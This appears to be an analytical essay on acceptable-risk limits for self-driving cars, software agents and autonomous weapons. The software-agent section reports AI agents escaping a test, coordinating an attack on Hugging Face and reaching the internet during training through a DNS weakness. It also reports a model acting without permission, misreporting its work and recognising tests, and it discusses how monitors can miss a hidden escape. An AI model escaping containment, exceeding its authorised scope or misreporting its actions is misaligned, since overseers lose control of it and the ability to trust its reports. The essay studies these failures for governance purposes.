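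A second study, by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re, used insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, property damage claims were 88 per cent lower and bodily injury claims 92 per cent lower than for the general driving population. Using claims avoids relying on police reports, which miss some crashes. But there were only two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers, so a few more would have changed the percentage noticeably.

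Both studies suggest that these cars, on these roads, were much safer than the average driver. The evidence is strong even though the company took part in both studies, because only a very large bias could reverse such differences. But the cars' advantage over careful and competent drivers would be smaller. If those drivers had half as many crashes as the average driver, an 85 per cent reduction would shrink to 70 per cent. The consultation also cautions that the findings concern one company and may not hold for others, or for British roads.

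Crash figures also do not show control gaps that have not yet caused a crash. A driver who speeds past a school every morning has such a gap, even if he has never hit a child.

### The school bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, because children may be about to cross. Waymo's cars often stopped, but the company explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that in some circumstances they set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its arm, while children might still be about to cross.

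People outside the company exposed the problem. Michigan Public (2025) reports that a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus in September 2025. NHTSA opened an investigation in October and judged, partly from the miles the cars had driven, that similar incidents had probably happened before. The school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19 cases, including one in which a car passed the bus while a student was still in the road.

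Waymo updated the software in November and filed a formal recall in December. The Austin district had asked it to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. Topka, who directed NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to ask whether the company would comply. Waymo refused. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its recent updates were sufficient. The district's police chief told WSMV that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment" (*Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025).

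The updates were not sufficient. Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the Austin district had counted 24 violations by January 2026. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gave a preliminary account of one of them, on 12 January, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

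Adding a human carries this risk when the machine would have handled the situation correctly alone, although nobody knows what this car would have done without the assistant's answer. Waymo's control over its cars depends on what the assistant can see, how long she has to look and what she knows about Texas school buses, so the gap was not only in the software.

NHTSA later opened a second inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging but weak evidence, because police can only issue a citation if somebody records the violation, and schools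 were closed for much of the summer.

The incidents caused no collisions, so they do not worsen Waymo's results in the crash comparisons. Even if they had, a few dozen events would be hard to detect among tens of millions of miles. The violations should also be measured per encounter with a stopped bus, rather than per mile, and that rate cannot be calculated from total mileage and violations.

The legal standards can also give different results in this case. Since five human drivers ignored the same bus, Waymo's cars might be no worse than average at stopping for school buses, and they are probably much safer overall. They could then pass a test of overall risk like the European one, though Europe also requires cars to obey traffic law. But a careful and competent driver waits for the children, so by that standard the cars had a control gap, regardless of how badly other people drive.

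### The cost of delay

If self-driving cars are already safer than people, keeping them off the road until every gap is closed will cost lives. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated that cost in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared a policy of allowing the cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. For each year, the number of deaths is roughly:

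(miles driven by people × their death rate) + (miles driven by machines × their death rate)

Kalra and Groves ran this calculation for hundreds of possible futures, varying factors such as how quickly people adopted the cars and how quickly the cars improved. The permissive policy saved more lives in nearly all of them, and in many it saved hundreds of thousands more.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that cars released early keep improving. If they improve at least as fast on the road as they would have in testing, early release can hardly increase total deaths, since the cars replace more dangerous drivers every year. It can increase them if early crashes turn the public against the technology. Suppose cars that are 10 per cent safer than people are released five years early. They prevent 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 years' worth of the deaths human drivers would have caused over the same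 miles. If the backlash delays cars that are 90 per cent safer by more than about seven months, it outweighs the gain, because 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 years. Early release could also weaken a company's incentive to fix the remaining faults.

Like other methods that compare totals, the model leaves out who bears the risk. If the cars saved ten adult passengers but killed one more child at a bus stop, nine fewer people would die, but the child's parents could still object that the company could have fixed the fault. A regulator has to consider both the passengers and the child, because it has a duty to protect people from human drivers as well as machines. The company has a more specific duty to the child, because its own cars endanger her.

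The harm from a delay also depends on its size. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year. If machines with an 85 per cent lower death rate could drive a tenth of those miles, postponing them for a year would lead to about 2,800 additional deaths (300 billion miles × 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles × 0.85). But Austin's school district asked Waymo to pause only at certain hours in one city. Even if Waymo had given up ten million miles, about five weeks' driving for its whole fleet in 2025, the same assumptions imply about 0.09 additional deaths. RAND's argument is therefore powerful against a national ban on cars that outperform people, but it gives Waymo very little reason to have refused the school district.

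A better reason would be that passengers would have travelled with human drivers during the pause, and human drivers also pass stopped school buses. If they pass them more often than Waymo's cars do, the pause would have made children less safe. Waymo could have supported this argument by counting how many stopped buses its cars had met and how many they had passed.

### Before launch, in operation and after a fault

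Before launch, the duty of moral control requires a company to show that its cars behave acceptably in the situations where people are most exposed, including rare ones. The company needs to test specific behaviours, because it cannot show this by accumulating miles. An authority should choose at least some of the tests. They also have to reflect local conditions, since a car trained where there are no school buses may treat one as an ordinary stopped vehicle. Starting with a small fleet also limits the damage from mistakes. Under a cap of 1,500 cars, like Europe's, a fleet averaging 50,000 miles per car would cover 75 million miles in a year. Even if the cars were only as safe as the average American driver, they would be expected to cause fewer than one death in that time.

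Once the cars are running, the company has to look for gaps rather than wait for a television station to find them. It should count near misses and violations as well as crashes, and divide these counts by the number of times its cars encountered the hazard. Britain plans an annual government report on how self-driving cars perform, which may reveal trends but would come too late for a fault that endangers children every school day. The company and the regulator should therefore agree in advance what kind and number of failures will require the company to withdraw its cars from a given setting.

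The choice between closing a gap and not deploying the cars applies separately to each setting. In other cases, Waymo has limited its driving while it worked on a remedy. It tightened its weather restrictions after some of its cars drove into standing water on fast roads, according to an NHTSA recall notice. It also restricted freeway driving in response to a fault that let cars enter closed construction zones, according to another NHTSA notice. California went further and barred the cars from its freeways altogether, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Keeping the cars away from school buses for a few hours a day would have been a similar precaution.

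The company then has to show that the repair works before it returns to the setting, and the rule of three is much easier to satisfy here. If the limit were one illegal pass for every 1,000 stopped buses, 3,000 encounters in a row without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that the car meets it. A company could stage many of these on a closed road with a borrowed bus. Waymo tested its software on Austin's school buses in December 2025, but a car still passed one in January after the remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. The tests therefore have to include the people who advise the car, working at their usual speed with the images they normally see.

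## What do limits on risk require of software agents?

Regulators can count crashes, even when they disagree about the right comparison. A software agent, which uses computer tools to pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, has no equivalent of a crash. In a single day of handling mail and meetings, the research leader's software assistant, which Baum and colleagues call the secretary agent, could send an unpublished manuscript to a rival, leave a student without supervision and offend a funder. The research leader would learn very little from a report that listed these only as "three incidents".

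It is also unclear what unit to use for the rate of incidents. European regulators can limit deaths per hour of driving because an hour on the road exposes people to a fairly familiar set of dangers. But an hour of the secretary agent's work might consist of forty refusals or one transfer of confidential files. Its tasks are open-ended, so testers cannot list the situations it will face, as they might for a car that drives in only one town.

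Human performance is also a less useful benchmark for software agents. A single reply can reasonably be compared with the work of a careful and competent secretary, but no secretary answers mail all day and all night. When hundreds of copies of the same agent work on one problem, there is no human performance to compare them with.

Some companies have proposed thresholds anyway. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) examined the policies AI companies use to decide whether they can safely build more capable models, focusing on the first version of Anthropic's. One of the six problems Kasirzadeh identified was that specific numerical thresholds lacked rigorous justification. Another was that several models together might cause a catastrophe, which a company could miss if it assessed each model separately.

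### How small errors add up

Let q be the chance that any one action stays within bounds, and n the number of actions in a run. If errors are independent, so that one error makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that the whole run stays within bounds is qⁿ. An agent that gets 999 actions in 1,000 right sounds reliable, but over 1,000 actions its chance of a clean run is only 37 per cent:

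0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

At 40 actions an hour, the secretary agent would take about 1,000 actions a day, so on most days it would overstep at least once. To have a 95 per cent chance of getting through a day without overstepping, it could overstep only once in about 19,500 actions on average.

A developer can therefore make the same agent look safe or dangerous by choosing whether to report failures per action or per run. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, put OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra through simulated hacking exercises before its release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software it relies on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which had fewer tests. If each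 run had consisted of 1,000 independent actions, an error rate of one in 2,900 actions would have produced the 29.2 per cent, and OpenAI could truthfully have described 99.97 per cent of the actions as safe.

In these exercises, the model sometimes invented identities, posted comments from fake accounts and tried to get malicious code into a software project. One violation led to the next, so it is a poor assumption that violations are independent. The exercises do not show how often the model would attack anyone in ordinary use, since OpenAI's standard safeguards were off and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

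Suppose an agent averages one error per 1,000 actions but makes its errors in bursts of 50, when it misreads its instructions. Then 98 per cent of runs are free of errors, instead of 37 per cent. The research leader would face errors on far fewer days, but those days would be much worse. And if thousands of people use the same agent, the same misreading could affect many of them at once.

Errors may also become more likely as a run goes on, which short tests would not detect. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs until it trained them to do so. If the error rate doubled from one to two in 1,000 halfway through a run of 1,000 actions, the chance of finishing without an error would fall from 37 to 22 per cent.

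An agent can go wrong even if it never oversteps in a single action. The secretary agent has a good reason each time it turns a student away, but together the refusals leave students without supervision. It may also forward a confidential manuscript to half a dozen people who each had some reason to ask, and so share it far more widely than the research leader would allow. In both cases q is 1 and the run still fails, because the fault is in the actions taken together and the formula counts only actions that are faulty on their own.

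### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills escaped from the test and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. Its investigators thought the agents' main aim was to find out how the test's scoring worked, which suggests that they were still pursuing their assigned task by means nobody had authorised.

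Agents in a sealed test environment need little control of their own, because they cannot reach anyone. This environment had a hole, so there was a control gap even before the agents used it, just as there would be for a delivery robot whose warehouse fence had a hole. If reasonable testing would have revealed the hole, OpenAI had already breached the duty of moral control. The agents did their damage during a test, so "do not deploy" has to cover more than releasing a product.

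OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence about the model's behaviour. It also halted work in its research clusters that let models run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet, and assessed each kind of work before allowing it to resume.

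OpenAI suspended this work, which fulfilled the duty not to run agents with a known gap. It tried to close the gap with stronger isolation and tighter network restrictions. It also extended its monitoring, which serves the duty to look for undiscovered gaps. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a suspicious event. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were supposed to pause the activity.

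An incident on 20 September tested this rule. An agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, used a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses to query a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. The alert met the August target, but if staff treated it as serious, the pause came well over an hour late. Part of the gap lay with the people supervising the agent, as it did with the Waymo car whose remote assistant gave it a wrong answer.

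OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had further precautions in place. The agent had apparently done little harm, so the company was responding to a danger rather than an injury, as the duty of moral control requires. But the new precautions failed within weeks, which is some evidence that the company resumed the work too early.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued without asking the user for permission, used outside tools when this might be unsafe, and misreported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope.

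Of the three responses, this one fits the duty best, because the company found a gap before release and kept the model from the public. Its motives may also have been commercial. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called withholding the model a normal decision because it would not have been good for users. The company fulfilled the duty whatever its motives, though they affect how much praise it deserves.

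It is harder to tell how much risk was acceptable. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. A rule against getting worse only works if the earlier model was safe enough. OpenAI's product announcement for GPT-6 Astra has the same weakness. In a test of difficult business tasks, OpenAI found that the model caused unintended outcomes, such as deleting data or exposing confidential information, 89 per cent less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. That percentage alone cannot show whether the risk is acceptable, because the new model's failure rate also depends on the older model's. If the older model failed in one task in ten, the new one would fail in about one in 90, but if the older model failed in one in 10,000, the new one would fail in about one in 90,000.

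Limiting the risk from an agent can conflict with making it persistent. GPT-6.1 Astra was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it remains hard to keep an agent in scope while letting it push through obstacles. An agent that asks permission for everything is useless, but a persistent agent has to distinguish obstacles it may work around from limits it must respect. Users benefit most from an agent's persistence, while strangers such as Hugging Face may be harmed by it, so users' preferences alone should not decide how much persistence to allow.

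OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it should train its most advanced models without live internet access. It now has its strongest models try to break out of their test environments, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. It also wants several layers of protection, so that a single failure does not lead to harm.

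Assuming that safeguards fail independently can understate the risk of an escape. Suppose a sealed environment and a monitor each fail to stop one escape attempt in 100. If their failures are independent, one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. But a model capable enough to get out of the environment may also be good at hiding the attempt from the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the attempts that get past the environment, one in 200 of all attempts succeeds, which is 50 times as many.

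### Do the rules set a limit?

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to reduce risks until the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. They must also test the system against thresholds defined beforehand. The Act gives no figure for acceptable risk, so providers must make the first judgement themselves.

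Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems that matches their risks, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing a system must be able to notice "unexpected performance", override the system and stop it. An inspector could show that a system had no working stop button, but Article 14 sets no level of risk at which a system becomes too dangerous to use. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. A secretary agent that only answers a researcher's mail would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not apply to it.

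The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the most capable models and large-scale dangers such as major cyberattacks or a loss of human control. Companies that sign it must define criteria for accepting such risks, normally as measurable tiers, and must not go ahead with a model that fails them. Testers could show that a model had reached a tier, but each company sets its own tiers, which mainly describe what a model can do rather than how often it does harm.

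OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company assesses systemic risks under EU and Californian law. It covers models that OpenAI has released and some internal uses in which a model might get around human oversight. The April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework* defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking, for example. When testers find that a model has reached either level, the company must make sure that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework doesn't give a number for "sufficiently". An internal group advises on this and the company's leaders decide, overseen by a board committee, so the company that benefits from a release also decides whether it is safe.

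Safety cases, which the draft international rules would require of carmakers, could make such decisions easier to examine. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses their use for the most advanced AI systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, which is very close to having no control gap. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

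Under the proposed guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and monitor runs with a system that can pause them automatically. They should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and stop if this passes a set threshold. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models, and they let whoever writes the safety case decide the acceptable level of risk.

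OpenAI later suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and prove their safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from December, notes that the proposal does not set an exact threshold.

None of these rules sets a maximum level of harm for a software agent. Some set narrower standards, such as a capability tier or OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dealing with an alert. These are useful, but a company could meet all of them and still run an agent that too often takes actions nobody authorised.

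### The normative agenda

Someone has to write down what an agent is authorized to do before anyone can count how often it exceeds that authority. Baum and colleagues use the term normative agenda for the instructions that the principal, the person in charge, sets out in advance. They think an agent needs one because checking each action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and occasional reviews of its overall results come too late. A human assistant can pick up an office's unwritten rules and ask when in doubt, but the principal has to make those rules explicit for a machine.

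The agenda starts with the agent's *purposes* and which takes priority when they conflict. The research leader might tell it to protect her writing time, but to put supervising students first. *Authorisation boundaries* then determine which actions, tools, data and correspondents are in scope. The agent might be allowed to decline invitations but not to send unpublished work outside the group.

No list of permissions will cover every case, so the agenda also contains *considerations*, the values and commitments that should guide the agent in cases the rules don't anticipate. Baum and colleagues give the example of media requests. The agent may normally decline them, but one might come from a long-standing collaborator who is writing as a journalist. The principal could add an exception for this case, but there would always be another she hadn't thought of. If the agenda explains why she declines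 such requests, the agent is more likely to recognise when the reason does not apply.

*Escalation triggers* set out when the agent must hand a matter back. These might include uncertainty, a new situation, high stakes, or a worrying pattern in the agent's decisions. For example, the agent could alert the research leader once it had declined three students in a week, which would catch a fault that no check of individual actions could find.

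Once the agenda is written, the developer has to train the agent to follow it, build limits into the software, and add outside barriers such as a monitor or a sealed environment. The principal then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. If she finds that students keep losing out to journalists, she learns something about her priorities that she had never put into words. Students and collaborators should also be able to object, since she may not notice how the agent's decisions harm them.

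An agenda also makes a numerical limit possible. Suppose the research leader decides that the agent may wrongly send out a confidential document at most once in every 10,000 times it handles one. By the rule of three, handling confidential documents 30,000 times without a mistake would give 95 per cent confidence that the agent met the limit. Software testers can run thousands of simulated cases at once, which carmakers cannot do on real roads. However, an agent may recognise a simulation and behave better in it than in real use. The research leader would also need separate limits for other harms, such as missed supervision requests or deleted files.

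### How the agenda can fail

Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures by where they arise. In a *specification failure*, the principal leaves out something important, such as her commitment to students. In a *translation failure*, the system cannot turn a sound agenda into instructions the agent can use. In a *compliance failure*, the agent has the instructions but acts against them. In an *inspection failure*, nobody properly compares the agent's conduct with the agenda, either because the principal doesn't read the records or because the system produces a million entries that no human could read.

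The distinction helps identify who must fix a problem. The principal is responsible for a poor agenda or a careless inspection, and the provider for a system that cannot take up the agenda or doesn't obey it. GPT-6.1 Astra's decision to continue without permission was a compliance failure, which no user could have prevented by writing better instructions.

An agent's inaccurate reports also threaten inspection. Baum and colleagues cite experiments by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not. A principal who relies on the agent's own account may approve actions the agent never took. She needs records that the agent cannot write or change, which is a good reason to store them securely, as OpenAI proposes.

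The agenda can also become a formality, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge. A company could produce well-written agendas and regular inspection reports without changing what its agents do. They also acknowledge that the method takes a lot of the principal's time, and they limit it to agents with a single principal, leaving aside cases in which many agents interact. The July incident involved many interacting agents, so separate agendas for each of the 1,200 agents would not have been enough unless they also governed what the agents could do together.

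### Should such systems wait?

Baum and colleagues argue for deferring deployment because high-risk software agents need this kind of oversight and the record of deployed systems suggests they do not yet allow it. They leave open whether deploying the agents anyway would also violate Article 14.

The first premise is too strong if the aim is acceptable risk. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to order scan appointments by urgency. The agent follows a fixed list of rules, performs perfectly in every test, and cannot act outside the calendar. Baum and colleagues would still say that it fails one of their conditions, because a fixed list does not express the reasons behind the rules. But if the agent endangers nobody, it has no control gap, and patients might wait longer without it.

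They could reply that an agent that decides well in familiar cases may still decide badly in new ones, and that it needs the reasons for its rules to handle those. This is often true of open-ended work, so meeting the condition is good evidence of safety there, but not every safe system has to meet it. Another reason for the condition may be that patients deserve an explanation of why they had to wait, but the hospital's staff can give one if they know the reasons for the rules.

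The conditions also do not guarantee safety. A secretary agent could still send out a confidential file once a week, even if it had an excellent agenda and readable records and its principal revised the agenda every evening. Baum and colleagues recognise that the agent must also follow the agenda in practice, but they do not specify how reliably, so their proposal needs a limit on risk too.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the system and can change quickly. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, whereas the AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked unauthorised targets more often than Sol in simulations. Both results may be right, since the tests and safeguards differed. Neither shows whether a principal could inspect the model's work and correct it. A company that wants to deploy such an agent should therefore have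 to show that it meets the conditions in the setting where it will work.

Delaying a software agent can also do less harm than delaying a safer car. Keeping the car off the road leaves people with more dangerous drivers, but a researcher who waits a year for a secretary agent mostly has to answer more mail. Delay could do more harm if the agent would find security flaws in hospital systems before criminals do. Even then, to justify the added risk, the agent would have to help the hospital more than a more restricted version could.

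A restricted version will often be available. The secretary agent could sort mail and draft replies without being able to send anything. It could later send routine replies by itself but need approval for attachments, cancellations and anything to a new address. If only two of its 40 messages an hour needed approval, the research leader could check them and still keep most of the time she saved. She would have to read them properly, since people often approve a machine's suggestions too readily. She could remove each restriction once the agent's record justified it, and put it back if the record got worse.

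## Are there tasks that no level of safety makes it right to delegate?

Few people would object to letting the secretary agent send mail once it is safe enough, but killing may be different. Suppose an army has a drone that patrols the front line, picks out enemy soldiers and fires on them without human approval. It wrongly kills one civilian in every 1,000 attacks, the army's soldiers wrongly kill four, and an impartial authority has rightly set the limit at two. On these invented figures, the drone's risk is acceptable, so it has no control gap.

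Many people would still object to letting the drone decide whom to kill. Philosophers and lawyers have offered three explanations that do not depend on how often the drone makes mistakes.

### Someone to answer for each death

Sparrow's 2007 paper on killer robots starts from the premise that an army may kill in war only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths. He thinks an army owes its enemies at least this much, because taking responsibility for their deaths shows that their lives matter. He considers three candidates for this responsibility and rejects each of them. He argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they warned the army that the weapon would sometimes choose the wrong target. It would also be unfair to blame the commanding officer, whose orders do not determine which target the weapon picks. The weapon itself cannot suffer, so nobody could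 really punish it. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use weapons that choose their own targets. He compares them to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but cannot be held fully responsible for them.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that responsibility gaps are incoherent, because blame cannot be fitting if nobody can bear it. But Sparrow could restate his argument without mentioning blame. He could say that killing is permissible only if someone is prepared to answer for it, which is a coherent condition even if nobody meets it. Similarly, a surgeon may normally operate only if the patient has agreed.

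In this form, however, the condition looks easier to meet than Sparrow allows. Before launching the drone, the officer could accept responsibility for whatever it does. Sparrow thinks this would be unfair to her because she does not control its choices. But an artillery officer does not control exactly where each shell lands either. He knows roughly how many will fall wide, and he answers for the decision to fire. If the drone's officer knows its error rate equally well, holding her responsible seems no less fair than holding him responsible. If she does not know it, she should not launch the drone, but that objection is about risk rather than responsibility.

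### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser gave two arguments against autonomous weapons in 2015. The first is that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, which requires abilities, such as moral imagination, that robots cannot have. For the second, they suppose that a machine could make the same decisions as a conscientious soldier, or better ones. They argue that it still would not make them for the right reasons, so its killings would be morally deficient in at least one respect.

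Purves and his co-authors imagine a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnic group. His country goes to war against them for a just cause, and he enlists. He obeys the laws of war and kills only people whom any soldier could permissibly kill. There still seems to be something wrong with sending him if the army could send someone with better motives. In their view, a machine has a similar defect because it acts for bad reasons or for no reasons at all.

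The comparison between the racist soldier and the drone is weaker if the drone has no reasons, because the soldier's hatred insults his victims while the drone has no attitude towards them. Nobody objects to a missile because it lacks good motives. Purves and his co-authors can answer that a missile does not choose its target, but people still choose to launch the drone, and they may do so for good reasons. Whether those reasons are enough depends on how much of the decision the army leaves to the drone.

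An action can also be deficient in one respect without being wrong overall. Over 1,000 attacks, the drone would spare three civilians whom soldiers would have killed. It would be hard to justify those deaths to the three civilians by saying that soldiers kill for better reasons. The argument is much stronger when soldiers and the drone are equally accurate, because the army then has some reason to prefer soldiers, and using them would not kill more civilians.

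### The dignity of the people killed

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made an influential version of the argument from dignity in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He thought that something neither moral nor mortal should not have power over human life and death. On this view, the victim has a right to have the decision to kill made by a human being, who can understand what a life is worth. Delegating that decision to a drone violates this right even when the target is legitimate.

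But much ordinary warfare would violate the claim too. An artillery crew fires at a map reference several kilometres away without considering any particular person who may be there. A defender of the argument can say that somebody at least decided to fire at that place and time. But somebody also decided to send the drone to that stretch of the front, so the difference may be only one of degree. The defender can instead accept that the artillery crew also violates the soldiers' dignity, but then the argument is no longer specifically about machines.

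The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, but mostly for other reasons. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons could be used without a significant risk of unlawful killing, because a soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender. It adds that police might use these weapons where the law allows force only as a last resort, and that criminals and armed groups might acquire them.

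The ICRC would confine other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its example of a more dangerous target is a civilian bus that carried troops but was back in civilian use by the time the weapon struck. The restriction makes sense as a way to limit risk, since a tank does not switch to civilian use. It fits the dignity argument less well, because tanks have crews, and when an autonomous weapon kills a crew by destroying their tank, a machine has selected the target.

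### A tolerance level for weapons

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller defended some autonomous weapons in their 2016 article "Just War and Robots' Killings". They think the central question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly. Robots take soldiers out of danger, but the army must not do this by moving the danger onto civilians. Like Sparrow, they start from just war theory, which does not let an army trade civilians' lives for its soldiers' safety just because the total number of deaths would fall.

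Simpson and Müller borrow the idea of a tolerance level from engineering. No engineer can guarantee that a bridge will never fail, so a public authority decides how reliable it has to be. They argue that regulators should likewise decide how often a weapon may kill the wrong person. If the weapon stays within that level and the army uses it as intended, a wrongful death may be nobody's fault. Otherwise, investigators can ask whether the manufacturer built it badly or the army used it in unapproved conditions.

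This is close to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's view that there is no control gap when the risk is acceptable. It answers Sparrow better than the incoherence argument does, because it explains why some deaths have no culprit without implying that anyone has escaped blame. But a tolerance level is harder to set and enforce for a weapon than for a bridge.

The first difficulty is whether to count civilian deaths per attack or in total. An army may attack more often if its drones are cheap and put no soldiers in danger. If its soldiers would wrongly kill four civilians in 1,000 attacks, a drone that wrongly kills a quarter as many per attack would still kill five in 5,000 attacks. Regulators therefore need to limit the total danger to people who live near the front as well as the rate of wrongful deaths per attack.

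Testing is also harder. By the rule of three, 1,500 test attacks without a wrongful killing would give 95 per cent confidence that the drone meets a limit of two in 1,000, but only if the battlefield resembles the tests. The enemy has a strong incentive to make it differ, for example by moving troops in farm vehicles.

Finally, a government that sets the tolerance level for its own weapons benefits from a lenient one. The civilians at risk usually live in another country and cannot vote that government out of office. This is a strong reason to want international rules, even for someone who thinks risk is the only problem with autonomous weapons.

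### Can emulated moral control satisfy the objectors?

For Purves and his co-authors, emulated moral control can never be enough, because their second argument concerns a machine that already behaves perfectly. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks cite their article only as an example of the view that machines cannot be moral agents, and do not discuss its further claim that behaving like a moral agent is not enough when the task is to kill.

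A person who can properly answer for the drone might satisfy Sparrow's demand, but better emulation would not. Meaningful human control could provide such a person through its tracing condition. It would satisfy Heyns only if that person also considered the particular attack. An engineer who wrote the targeting rules a year earlier would not be enough, because the engineer did not decide whether any particular person should die.

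Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could try to accommodate these objections within their theory. The risk that matters for a control gap includes the risk of wronging people. If a machine wrongs everyone it kills, the drone is certain to wrong its victims, so it has a control gap that no engineer can close. Their theory would then support a ban on such weapons.

But this puts the wrong in an odd place. If a soldier would have done nothing wrong by firing the same shot at the same person, the fault lies in the army's decision to leave the choice to a drone, not in the drone's conduct, which is what a control gap concerns. It is clearer to say that closing the control gap is necessary for delegating a task but may not be sufficient.

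Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reject a general ban on autonomous machines in reply to people who assume that the risks must be too high. This does not answer the objections of Purves and his co-authors or Heyns, who could accept every figure in the drone example and still object. But their objections do not establish that a ban is right, because it is unclear how many civilian deaths they could justify.

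### What governments have agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its existing protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) has been drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates it may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike.

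The group's July 2026 draft required both human control and low risk. According to the ICRC, it banned the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. It also called for realistic testing and for adequate predictability and reliability.

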